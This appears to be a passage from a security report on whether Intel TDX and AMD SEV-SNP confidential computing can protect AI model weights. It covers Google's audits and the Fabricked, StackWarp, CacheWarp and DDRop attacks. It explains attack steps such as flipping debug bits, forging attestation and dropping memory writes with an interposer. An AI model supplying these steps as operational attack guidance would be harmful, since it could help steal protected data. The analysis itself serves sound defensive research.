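Attestation does not prevent the attack. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*, Google's researchers said that a host can start a migration at any point in a virtual machine's life. It can therefore wait until the owner has checked an accurate attestation report and released the secrets. For an AI model, that could mean waiting until the virtual machine has decrypted the weights. TDX 1.5 does not notify a guest that its platform has changed after a migration, so the guest has no signal to request a new report.

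The flaw affects only migratable virtual machines. An owner can check the attestation report to see whether a machine is migratable and, if it is, refuse to release a key. Google had never enabled live migration in its production cloud, so its customers were not exposed. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state, "start import", which blocks the initialisation function once an import has begun.

Intel released the repaired module between September and December 2025 but delayed publication until February 2026. Cloud companies needed months to test and install the update, and customers had to change their attestation policies. The repair also depends on the migration policy, because a host can move a virtual machine from a repaired computer to a vulnerable one if the policy accepts old versions of the TDX Module.

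### Google's other four vulnerabilities

The second vulnerability was an arithmetic error in the code that reads imported records. A malicious package could make the code subtract eight from its count of the bytes left in the buffer when fewer than eight remained. The count wrapped around to nearly four billion, and the code kept reading past the end of the buffer. Other limits kept the leak to about 8 kilobytes of the TDX Module's working memory. The leaked memory contained no customer data as such, but it revealed memory addresses and a secret value that the module uses to detect tampering. Both would help an attacker exploit some other bug.

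The remaining three exploit speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and starts on the next instructions before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, which an attacker can detect by measuring how long memory accesses take. A program can therefore check every input correctly and still leak data. The Spectre attacks exploited this problem, and hardware has not solved it, so programmers have to find the dangerous places and insert an instruction that makes the processor wait.

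Google found such places in three parts of the TDX Module:

- the code that handles a guest's attempts to read or write certain processor registers
- two functions that help to reclaim an encryption key when a virtual machine shuts down
- two functions that bind a migration helper to a virtual machine

All three flaws scored 4.1, at the low end of medium severity. Swidowski and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit them but do not present working exploits. The first flaw could let a malicious guest read the module's memory one bit at a time.

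### Whether the first team examined the same code

Hania and colleagues list in their scope both "all code changes and new code" since version 1.0 and most of the older code. Google's five findings relate to that scope in different ways.

| Google's finding | Was it in the first review's scope? | What the reports leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from "migratable" to "debug" | Yes, if the code existed: the team emphasised migration and examined the import of attributes | Whether the import could already pause |
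| Arithmetic error in reading imported records | Yes, if the code existed: the team found other missing checks in the same process | Whether the faulty code existed, and whether anyone examined it |
| Speculative leak in register handling | Probably: the leak runs through code that supports partitioning | Whether the code existed, and whether the team considered speculation |
| Speculative leak in reclaiming keys | Uncertain: these functions are probably older code, and the team covered only most of that | Whether the team covered these functions, and whether it considered speculation |
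| Speculative leak in binding a helper | Yes: the team described the main binding function and found flaws in a feature that used it | Whether the vulnerable lines existed, and whether the team considered speculation |

For each of the five vulnerabilities, we can't tell whether Intel added the code after the first review, or whether the first team examined it and judged it safe. An Intel advisory (2026) lists the last affected versions, such as 1.5.20 for two generations of Xeon, but not the first. Comparing the source code that Microsoft received with the code that Google reviewed would show which lines both teams had, but not what the first team thought of them.

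The debug flaw that Google found was in the import function, which the first review may already have improved. Before that review, the function did not check that an incoming virtual machine was migratable. Intel added a check, and the code in Google's report contains one that matches the description. If the two checks are the same, the remaining problem was that a host could change the attributes after the module had checked them.

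The first team may also have had a different attacker in mind. In its migration attacks, a malicious migration helper aided the host by disclosing the session key. Google's attack works even when the helper is honest.

The most likely reason the first team missed the three speculative flaws is that it was not looking for them. Its list of attack vectors includes one possible side channel, through the interface to the server's management controller, but does not mention speculative execution. This is only an inference from the list, since the team may have considered speculative execution without writing about it.

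None of the five vulnerabilities Google found were among the six the first team found. Intel had fixed those six before Google started, so the lack of overlap is not a fair basis for estimating how many flaws remained.

TDX certainly had other flaws. In August 2025, during Google's review, Intel's *2025.2 IPU* (2025) disclosed a locking flaw in the TDX Module, and another advisory from Intel (2025) disclosed low-severity flaws in TDX firmware, including a predictable random-number seed. The advisory for Google's five vulnerabilities also included a sixth, found by an Intel employee. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced three further flaws found by its own staff, one of them a high-severity authentication error. They affected versions up to 1.5.28, which is newer than the versions that fixed Google's findings. Intel doesn't say when the faulty code entered the module, so both reviews may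 have missed these three flaws, or the flaws may have been introduced later.

### Code for features that a customer does not use

Turning migration off protects a virtual machine from the debug flaw, but not from every flaw in the migration code. An attacker exploits the arithmetic error, for instance, by importing his own virtual machine and helper. The victim's settings make no difference, because both machines depend on the same TDX Module.

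Swidowski and colleagues suggest letting the operator disable migration or partitioning for the whole computer when the TDX Module starts. Nobody could turn it back on while the module was running, and the attestation report would show the setting. Owners of model weights could then insist on a computer where the migration code cannot run. This seems sensible, especially as Intel sometimes ships code for a feature before the rest of the feature is ready. Google's reviewers skipped the migration helper because it was not yet ready for review, but the code in the module that supports it was already in production.

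### What the AI tools contributed

Google's team used two general-purpose AI tools. One was NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that a user uploads. The reviewers used it to search Intel's manuals, white papers and source code, not to look for bugs.

The reviewers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was most successful when searching for speculative execution vulnerabilities. Their instructions described the pattern to look for: an input that the attacker controls, a check on that input, and a later step that depends on data outside the permitted range. They ran the search on 97 of the TDX Module's functions, one at a time, which took about five hours and produced about 200 reports.

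Most of the reports were useless. Nearly half were duplicates, and many others described leaks that would be hard to exploit or would reveal only memory that the attacker could already read. Sorting through them took the reviewers about three days and left 16 distinct cases:

- Nine were real instances of the pattern that Intel had already fixed.
- Five were new, and Intel agreed that they affected security. They led to three public identifiers, which account for three of the five vulnerabilities.
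- Two would be exploitable only on a processor that behaved differently from Intel's.

Finding three vulnerabilities in a few days' work is a good result, even if they were the least severe of the five. The task suited the tool because the pattern was easy to describe and each function had its own source file.

Gemini was less useful for finding memory and logic errors. The reviewers found that its reports were convincing but took a long time to check, and that it sometimes missed an input check just before the line it flagged. It also tended to keep its conclusions within a conversation, so they had a fresh session review its reports before a person read them.

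Some of Gemini's mistakes came from the peculiar design of TDX. For example, it reported that functions could corrupt the host's memory, which doesn't matter when the host is the attacker. Its analysis of the module's unusual memory management was also wrong, so it reported errors that could not occur. The source code alone slightly exceeded the million tokens the model could process at once, so the reviewers had to give it fragments and leave out much of the documentation on how the hardware behaves.

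Valamehr quotes Andrés Lagar-Cavilla of Google Cloud as saying that the companies were finding vulnerabilities in live migration and partitioning with "advanced AI tools like Gemini". This is accurate for the speculative leaks, but a reader could easily take it to include the debug flaw. Swidowski and colleagues do not credit Gemini with finding that flaw or the arithmetic error.

Gemini did help with one smaller search. While comparing versions 1.0 and 1.5, the reviewers noticed that Intel had corrected a piece of assembly code that changed a register without declaring it to the compiler. They used Gemini and manual analysis to look for the same mistake elsewhere and found several more instances. None was exploitable in the compiled module, but a later change to the code or the compiler could have made one dangerous.

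The older automated tools contributed less. Frama-C flagged several possible memory errors, but all were false alarms. Preparing the code for it did expose the inconsistent pointer handling behind one of the speculative leaks. CodeQL, which searches code for patterns, also produced few findings.

The reviewers did not have Gemini test its own reports by writing exploits, because most of the work with Gemini came before TDXplore was ready and they expected the models of the time to struggle with the long sequence of calls needed to put TDX into the right state. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its failures here are a poor guide to what newer models would miss.

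## Flaws found in AMD SEV-SNP after years in production

AMD introduced SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, in March 2021 with its third generation of EPYC server processors, code-named Milan. Google reviewed SEV-SNP with AMD's cooperation, and AMD fixed the flaws that the review found. Academic researchers have since broken SEV-SNP several times using only software. Two of these attacks, Fabricked and StackWarp, became public in 2026. Fabricked exploits a missing check in a kind of firmware that Google had reviewed, while StackWarp exploits a control bit in the processor core, which the review largely did not cover.

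### Google's review of the secure processor

Much of SEV-SNP's work is done by the secure processor, a small ARM processor inside the EPYC chip that runs separately from the main cores. It creates each virtual machine's encryption key, loads the key into the memory-encryption engine and produces attestation reports. The hypervisor manages a virtual machine's lifecycle by sending commands to the secure processor's firmware.

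*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a review that lasted several months. The review started in 2021, according to the Google reviewers' slide presentation *Securing the Unseen*, so it was probably not finished before Milan went on sale. AMD gave the team the secure processor's source code and production chips to attack, whereas Google's reviewers of TDX 1.0 had no such hardware. Forshaw (2022) reports 19 issues, all of which AMD fixed.

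The reviewers assumed an attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the machine's settings at boot, and who could plug in a malicious device. They excluded physical attacks on the memory bus. They spent most of their time on the firmware that handles SEV commands and on its cryptographic library, and used several methods:

- They ran the Wycheproof tests on real chips and on the source code compiled for an ordinary PC. The PC version revealed a signature check that wrote 24 bytes past the end of a buffer.
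- They fuzzed the firmware's commands. The fuzzer mostly rediscovered shallow bugs, but it also found a new one that let a hypervisor create several guests with the same encryption key.
- They programmed a circuit board to behave like a malicious device, which exposed two main vulnerabilities.
- They read the design and the code by hand.

One of their attacks exploited a shared buffer that the firmware used for intermediate results and did not clear between commands. When the firmware exported a guest's memory, it could calculate the authentication code over slightly more data than it had encrypted, so the code also covered leftovers from an earlier command. The team arranged for the leftovers to be 15 known bytes and one secret byte, then tried the secret byte's 256 possible values until the code matched. By repeating this for each byte, they could recover a victim's whole memory. The victim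 was using an older form of SEV, which was designed for an honest hypervisor, but Milan's firmware serves both these guests and SEV-SNP guests.

The reviewers also found that AMD had only partly fixed a flaw Google reported in 2019. The original attack made the firmware use its private key with a point on a weak elliptic curve. AMD's fix checked that the point was on the curve the caller named, but not that the firmware would use that curve. The reviewers could not exploit the gap because the numbers they needed did not fit in the certificate.

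Cohen and colleagues concluded that the firmware "meets a high security bar", the same words Google's reviewers used about TDX a year later. AMD's security team endorsed a similar verdict in Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen's *Security through collaboration*.

### The table that guards guest memory

SEV-SNP keeps a "reverse map table", which records the owner of each page of memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page, the processor checks the table and blocks the write. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold it.

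Google's reviewers showed that one unauthorised write to those entries is enough to defeat SEV-SNP. The attacker first makes the table writable, then uses it to access the page where the secure processor stores a guest's settings. One setting is a debug bit that, when on, exposes the guest's memory, as TDX's "debug" attribute does. The page is encrypted, so the attacker can't set the bit directly, but changing the encrypted data scrambles the decrypted result, which has an even chance of turning the bit on.

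The reviewers found several ways to make the first write, and also a way to change a guest's settings without that write. The second approach used the Data Fabric, the network inside the processor that routes some addresses to the memory chips and others to devices. The secure processor's firmware did not check which kind of address it had received, so the reviewers could place a guest's settings page on their own circuit board and change its contents at will. AMD changed the firmware to check that the routing was locked and that the addresses led to real memory.

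### Fabricked: an initialisation that never reaches memory

In August 2025, a team at ETH Zurich told AMD that an attacker could still manipulate the routing. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware but has no physical access. SEV-SNP is designed to withstand an attacker who controls both, because the motherboard's maker supplies the boot firmware and a cloud company may design its own boards.

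When an EPYC machine starts, the secure processor sets the routing rules for memory before the main cores run. The boot firmware cannot change these rules, but it sets the rules for device addresses. The firmware is then supposed to have the secure processor lock the routing registers, but the secure processor did not check that they had been locked.

The researchers modified the boot firmware of an ASRock server board to skip the lock request. At first the machine restarted before loading the operating system. When they also removed the message notifying the secure processor that booting is complete, the machine started normally with the registers unlocked.

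This should have done little harm, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important at device addresses. However, the researchers found that the Data Fabric applied the device rules first when a request came from the secure processor, even if the address belonged to memory. It did not do this for the main cores. An attacker can exploit the difference as follows:

1. The hypervisor writes its own entries in the memory set aside for the reverse map table.
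2. It adds a device rule that covers the same addresses.
3. It asks the secure processor to initialise SEV-SNP. The secure processor writes a safe table, but the Data Fabric diverts the writes and they never reach memory. The initialisation still reports success.
4. The hypervisor removes the device rule, and the machine starts using the attacker's table.

The hypervisor can now carry out the debug-bit attack that Google's reviewers had described. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The worst case took 21 attempts, but the guest cannot detect failed attempts, so the attacker can keep trying. As with the debug flaw in TDX 1.5, a malicious host could wait until a model's owner has released the key before attacking.

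The researchers also forged attestation. They saved the measurement of a genuine virtual machine, started a modified one, and replaced its measurement with the saved one before the modified machine requested a report. The attack worked every time. An owner who relied on the report could release the key to the attacker's software.

An intruder who controls only the hypervisor may be unable to do any of this, because some motherboards reject boot firmware that the vendor has not signed. This check does not protect against the vendor, or against an operator who can install its own firmware.

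AMD could have found the missing check before release simply by starting a machine without sending the lock request and seeing whether SEV-SNP still initialised. The ETH Zurich team had to reverse-engineer the boot firmware to find the request, but AMD supplies much of that code. The routing problem would have taken more work to find, because testers would have needed to send requests to the same address from the main cores, the secure processor and devices, and compare where they went.

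The 2022 review centered on the secure processor's firmware and assumed an attacker who controlled the boot settings. The reviewers prompted AMD to add a check that the routing was locked. Yet AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), attributes Fabricked to a "missing lock verification". The 2022 check may have covered different registers, or AMD may have failed to carry it over to newer firmware. The advisory doesn't make clear which, because it describes the problem as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", AMD's newest generation, but also lists updates for Milan and the generation between them. Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5. If AMD did fail to carry the check over, it could have caught the mistake by retesting the 2022 repair on each generation.

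AMD's description also leaves out the order in which the Data Fabric applies its rules. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or intentional. They warned that locking the registers alone would not be enough, because malicious boot firmware could add an overlapping rule before the lock. The secure processor would also need to rebuild its map of memory afterwards. *BREAKFAST* (2026), by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes another attack from the same group. It moves the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management unit, and again changes where the secure processor's requests go.

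The ETH Zurich researchers had considered testing Intel's equivalent, TDX, but its checking mechanism was proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published some of its firmware's source code, which helped the researchers find the debug bit. The lack of a similar attack on TDX may therefore be partly because TDX is harder to study.

### CacheWarp: an attack that Google had tested for

Before Fabricked, another attack had already succeeded in an area that Google had examined. During the 2022 review, the team had tested an instruction called INVD, which is supposed to empty the processor's cache without saving its contents to memory. A processor often keeps new data in the cache before writing it to memory. If a hypervisor could discard that data, a guest would continue with old values, as though some of its writes had never happened.

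To test this, the reviewers enabled SEV-SNP, shut down all but one core and saved the cache to memory. They then wrote a new value and executed INVD, but the new value was still there. They got the same result when they changed the reverse map table, and inferred that INVD did not discard data, at least with SEV-SNP enabled.

*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) used the INVD instruction to undo selected writes inside a guest. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3005 CacheWarp* explains that an attacker could use this to make a system accept a failed login. In November 2023, AMD attributed the flaw to "improper or unexpected behavior" of INVD and released a microcode update for Milan. Google's test may have missed the flaw because of how its machine was configured, or because it tried only one sequence of operations. A wider test would have repeated the experiment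 with different processor settings and with a guest running.

### StackWarp: moving a guest's stack pointer

Several of the CacheWarp researchers, who work at the CISPA research centre in Germany, later found a related attack, described in *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor but cannot read the guest's memory or run code inside the guest. The attack requires simultaneous multithreading, a common feature that lets each processor core run two threads at once.

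Programs keep local variables and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack. A return address tells the processor where to continue when a function ends. The stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. When a program pushes a value onto the stack, the processor writes the value and moves the pointer. AMD's cores save time with a circuit called the stack engine, which tracks these movements and updates the pointer later.

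An undocumented control bit turns the stack engine on or off for the whole core. If the host changes the bit on one thread, instructions already in progress on the other thread may still behave as if the old setting applied. The attack uses this in two stages:

1. The hypervisor runs its own code on both threads. One thread pushes a chosen number of values onto the stack while the other turns the stack engine off. The values reach memory, but the pointer doesn't move, and the unfinished adjustment remains in the core.
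2. The hypervisor starts the guest on the first thread and turns the engine back on from the other. The core applies the unfinished adjustment to the guest's stack pointer.

In tests on a fourth-generation EPYC processor, the researchers could move the stack pointer by up to 640 bytes in either direction. If they do this just before a function ends, the guest reads the wrong return address and can skip the rest of another function. For example, suppose a program compares two passwords and gets a non-zero result because they differ. A second function would normally convert that result to "no", but if the attacker makes the guest skip that function, the program may treat the non-zero result as "yes".

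In 100 trials, the shift reached the guest at the intended instruction 92 times and slightly less precisely another three times. It affected the host four times, without causing a crash. The researchers bypassed a simple password check in 44 of 50 attempts. They also carried out four complete attacks: recovering an RSA private key from one faulty signature, logging in through OpenSSH without the password, gaining administrator access through the sudo program, and running code in the guest's kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel could copy any weights the virtual machine had decrypted.

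Experience with CacheWarp made some of this work faster. A researcher at the security company SCHUTZWERK says he helped produce the sudo attack within two hours, after a colleague asked which function he had examined for CacheWarp.

The CISPA team found StackWarp with an automated search. The host changed writable bits in the processor's control registers on one thread while an SEV-SNP guest on the other ran short test programs and checked their results. The search on the fourth-generation EPYC processor found one bit that repeatedly changed the guest's results instead of crashing the machine. The team then confirmed that the bit had the same effect on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The same search on Intel processors found only crashes.

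AMD could have run this search on the first chips from the factory, and it would have known about its own undocumented bits from the start. A review of public documentation could not have found this flaw. Google's later review of TDX chose which registers to examine partly by their descriptions, which outsiders don't have for undocumented bits.

The stack engine was largely outside Google's 2022 review. AMD had provided the source code for the secure processor but not the design of the main cores. The reviewers did find a mistake in the main cores' microcode, which accepted pointers to a 2-megabyte region although the firmware had reserved only 1 megabyte. But they found it by studying how the cores and the secure processor worked together, an interaction that does not involve the stack engine.

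### How long the flaws lasted

| | StackWarp | Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest server processor for which AMD lists a fix | Milan, launched in March 2021 | Milan, launched in March 2021 |
| Report to AMD | 24 March 2025 | 3 August 2025 |
| Time from launch to report | 4 years | 4 years and 4 months, or about 10 months if only Zen 5 was vulnerable |
| First fix sent to server makers | 30 June 2025 | 26 November 2025 |
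| Time from report to first fix | 14 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Publication by AMD | 15 January 2026 | 14 April 2026 |

The StackWarp defect is older than SEV-SNP. AMD introduced Zen in 2017, and the researchers reproduced the defect on a Zen 1 laptop processor. Changing the control bit requires full control of the host, so an attacker who could do it on an ordinary computer would gain nothing new. The defect became a vulnerability when AMD began to promise protection against the host. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC as unaffected because they do not support SEV-SNP. A company that adds a new kind of attacker to its threat model therefore has to test its old circuits again.

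AMD rated both flaws as fairly mild, scoring Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and StackWarp 3.2 on one version of the severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. AMD recorded no loss of confidentiality for either flaw, even though the researchers had used Fabricked to read a guest's memory and StackWarp to recover a private key. A customer who relied on these scores to decide what to patch first could leave a model's weights exposed for longer than necessary.

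### How a fix reaches the customer

The fix dates in AMD's advisories are when AMD released updates to server makers, not when customers were protected. To fix a flaw in the platform firmware, the server maker has to build AMD's update into new boot firmware for each board, and the operator then has to install it. When AMD disclosed CacheWarp, Supermicro was still working on its BIOS update, according to the company's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3005*.

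Operators can install some fixes faster because they can load microcode and SEV firmware into a running machine without replacing the boot firmware (AMD, 2023). AMD released separate microcode updates for StackWarp in July 2025, five months before the full firmware package for fourth-generation servers. It listed no such option for Fabricked, so operators had to install new boot firmware.

Milan machines also need a minimum version of the firmware package before they can load future microcode updates this way, according to AMD's bulletin on another SEV flaw. Operators running an older package might be unable to apply an urgent fix quickly.

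### Checking for a fix through attestation

An SEV-SNP attestation report includes version numbers for the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. AMD's advisories list the minimum version numbers for each fix, and a model's owner can add these minimums to the key policy.

These minimums go out of date. For one earlier flaw, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers to look for SEV-SNP firmware version 24 and microcode version 219. On a standard Milan processor, AMD's fix for Fabricked requires firmware version 29, and its fix for StackWarp requires microcode version 222. An owner who still used the old minimums would send the key to a machine vulnerable to both attacks.

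The version numbers also depend on the processor. The fix for Fabricked is version 29 on Milan but version 5 on the newest generation, so the owner has to know which chip produced the report. For Milan, AMD specifies a separate "mitigation bit" that shows whether that fix is present.

The operator cannot simply run old firmware and claim it is new. According to Cohen and colleagues, each chip has a signing key that depends on its firmware versions, and older versions cannot obtain the keys of newer ones. Fabricked can replace the measurement of a guest's software, but Schlüter and colleagues did not show that it could forge a newer firmware version. Requiring a minimum firmware version should therefore keep weights off a machine vulnerable to Fabricked, even though the attack can forge other parts of the machine's report.

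Owners can set the right minimum only after AMD publishes it. AMD published the numbers for Fabricked in April 2026, more than four months after the first fix. It added those for StackWarp on 27 February 2026, six weeks after announcing the flaw.

Cloud companies need advance notice to install a fix before the flaw becomes public, but confidential computing treats them as possible attackers. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left AMD to decide whom to tell. An owner of valuable model weights can reduce the risk by requiring the newest firmware even when AMD has given no reason to update, but may then have to reject some machines until their operators install it.

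## Attacks on the memory bus that vendors place outside their threat models

Requiring the newest firmware does not protect a model's owner from someone who can reach the server's memory modules. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that makes a server's memory discard writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. They used it to read the memory of a TDX virtual machine and to forge attestation. The attack needs an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and the parts cost $159. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD both said the attack was outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

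### Why no earlier test found the problem

Google's reviewers excluded physical attacks from their work on TDX 1.0, and attacks on the memory bus from their work on SEV-SNP. Daniel Moghimi of Google worked on both DDRop and the review of TDX 1.5, so a lack of skill does not explain the exclusions. The TDX 1.5 review concentrated on the TDX Module's code, and DDRop works even when that code runs as Intel intended.

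The exclusions in a test report matter to a buyer as much as the findings do. If a test finds a flaw, the vendor can fix it and the buyer can ask about it, but the list of findings looks the same whether testers tried an attack and failed or never tried it. Public lists of vulnerabilities may not help either. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a flaw, for two earlier interposer attacks on SGX, so a buyer who searched only for CVEs would miss both.

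### Freshness, and why large memories lack it

Encryption stops an attacker from reading data in memory, and an integrity check detects data that someone has altered. Neither shows that the data are up to date. Freshness is the guarantee that when the processor reads from an address, it gets the data it last wrote there.

Suppose a program changes a setting from "allow" to "deny", and an attacker stops the change from reaching memory. The memory still holds the old encrypted "allow". If it also holds an integrity code for the setting, that code is old too, so the two still match. The processor then decrypts the old setting and uses it.

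A processor can detect this by keeping a counter for each block of memory and increasing it with every write. But there are far too many counters to fit on the chip, and if they are kept in ordinary memory, the attacker can restore an old counter along with the old data. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for safer memory, describes the usual solution, an integrity tree. Codes protect the counters, further codes protect those codes, and so on up to a root that fits inside the processor. To check a read, the processor works up the tree.

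This takes more time and space as memory grows. If each 64-byte block of the tree covers eight blocks on the level below, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 MB of memory and 12 levels for 1 TB. At 1 TB, it also takes up about 150 GB. The processor can stop climbing the tree when it reaches a block that is already in its cache, but a cache of the same size covers a 2,048 times smaller share of the larger memory, so more reads have to wait for extra blocks from memory.

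Early versions of SGX protected against stale data, but only in a small area of memory, 96 MB according to *SecDDR*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *Poster* that Intel weakened the encryption to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all lack this protection, known as freshness. Intel could not have kept the old design for large AI models, which would not fit in 512 MB.

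The change also made the encryption deterministic, so the same data written twice to the same address encrypts to the same value. An attacker watching the memory bus can't decrypt the data but can recognise a value that has appeared before. If the attacker knows what the processor stored the first time, he can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

### How a lost write defeats TDX

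DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, lets a module reject a faulty command and alert the processor. The DDRop interposer makes a write command look faulty, so the module ignores it. The interposer also blocks the alert, so the processor does not detect that the write was ignored.

The attacker needs one short visit to fit the board. The rest of the attack is done in software and requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which is already part of the threat model for confidential computing. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment, which made them easier to notice.

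The best writes to drop on TDX are those that set up page tables. A page table tells the processor which part of physical memory each of a virtual machine's addresses refers to. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only the TDX Module change them, because a hypervisor that could edit them could connect one machine to another's memory. Whenever the module adds a page to a table, it fills the page with empty entries. The attack takes advantage of this:

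1. The attacker starts his own virtual machine and leaves data of his choice in memory that will become part of its page table.
2. The TDX Module writes the empty entries, but the interposer makes the memory discard them.
3. The processor reads the attacker's old data as page-table entries. His virtual machine can now reach any physical address on the computer.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. They used it in two ways.

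In one attack, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. TDX encrypts the victim's settings with a different key, so the attacker scrambles them until the debug bit turns on. Google's reviewers and the Fabricked team did the same on AMD. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original encrypted settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

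The other use was to forge attestation for the attacker's own virtual machine. The virtual machine's settings are encrypted with its own key, so the attacker can set them to any values he chooses. He replaces the measurement of his software with that of an approved image and asks for a report, which the TDX Module signs.

By default, TDX uses the single-bit check, which Intel calls logical integrity. The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a code that depends on the memory encryption key. This mode blocks the attack on the victim's settings, because the attacker's machine writes with the wrong key, but it still allows forged attestation, because there the attacker's machine uses the right key. This is a serious gap for a model's owner, because the host often already stores the encrypted weights and needs only a forged report to get the key that decrypts them.

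DDRop achieves less on AMD. SC Media describes its impact on SEV-SNP as "more limited", and De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged attestation only for TDX. This is probably because an AMD hypervisor manages the corresponding page tables itself, and the processor checks the mappings against the reverse map table. Dropping a write to those page tables would probably gain the attacker nothing new.

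SEV-SNP is still vulnerable to lost writes, which can leave a guest working with old data, much as in CacheWarp. The CacheWarp attacker discarded writes with a processor instruction. AMD fixed that attack but treats a similar effect as out of scope when an interposer causes it. Fabricked defeated SEV-SNP completely by stopping writes from reaching the reverse map table, so losing certain writes can be just as harmful on AMD.

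### Earlier attacks and their falling cost

Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on a setup for attacking the memory bus, which they built from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. People who run services on TEEs have often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. That argument had some basis in 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, spied on SGX by watching which addresses the processor requested. Chuang and colleagues estimate that this kind of setup costs about $170,000.

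The table below uses the research teams' own cost figures, as reported in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* for BadRAM, Keysight (2025) for Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* for WireTap. "SGX" here means the server version.

| Attack | Cost of parts | Access needed, besides control of the host's software | Systems affected | Result |
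|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | The configuration chip on a memory module | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation and backdoors in protected virtual machines |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | An interposer on DDR4 memory | SGX, SEV-SNP | Reading and changing protected memory on SGX; forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR4 memory | SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
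| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR5 memory | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation keys on Intel, and of a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | One brief visit to fit an interposer on DDR5 memory | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Debug mode and forged attestation on TDX; less on SEV-SNP |

De Meulemeester and colleagues exclude their labour and development from the $159, though these were presumably the most expensive part. But they have published the board designs and firmware, so another attacker can skip much of that work.

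BadRAM and Battering RAM rely on aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same location in memory. A processor may protect one address and leave the other unprotected. BadRAM creates aliases by changing the chip that reports a memory module's size to the computer. Intel's systems already checked for aliases at start-up, according to *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM team's account, and AMD released firmware to deal with the problem. Battering RAM then evaded the start-up checks by creating aliases only after the computer booted.

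WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption without changing the memory's contents. When a processor signs something, it may look up a series of stored values that depends on the secret key. TEE.fail recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature by matching the encrypted values on the bus to a dictionary. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's service classed it as up to date.

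An attacker with such a key doesn't need to touch the victim's server. He can buy a server, extract its key at home, and forge reports for any other computer. A key-release service that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor therefore relies on the physical security of every such processor in the world, including those in attackers' homes. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the checks while running GPU workloads outside any TEE.

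### The dispute over physical access

Intel says it never promised to stop these attacks. It says it stated in 2021 that, when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and does not protect integrity or guard against replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later attack does not change this. AMD also planned no mitigation and referred to its existing threat model, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) for Battering RAM and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for TEE.fail.

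The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs. A technician or contractor could install the board, someone could plant it while the server was in transit, or the authorities could compel the operator to give them access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so it too would need only brief access.

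Both sides describe the products accurately, but the vendors' threat model is awkward. Vendors treat the operator's software as hostile but trust the operator's staff with the hardware. Intel has also made its own position unclear, because its security objectives for TDX include resisting "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing. Monitoring the memory bus with an interposer is a form of memory probing, and hobbyists can now build an interposer.

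Some attacks treated as physical can also be carried out from software. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack called Download More RAM, which creates aliases by rewriting a memory module's configuration chip from software. The attacker needs privileged access to the computer but not physical access. The researchers broke protections in Windows on consumer memory, not a server TEE, and the attack works only on modules whose makers left the chip unlocked. On computers with those modules, it would be a mistake to dismiss this kind of aliasing as a physical attack.

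AMD sometimes fixes vulnerabilities to physical attacks. In August 2026, it disclosed a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) calls the attack outside the threat model but lists firmware fixes. AMD may have been more willing to fix this flaw because it could do so with an update.

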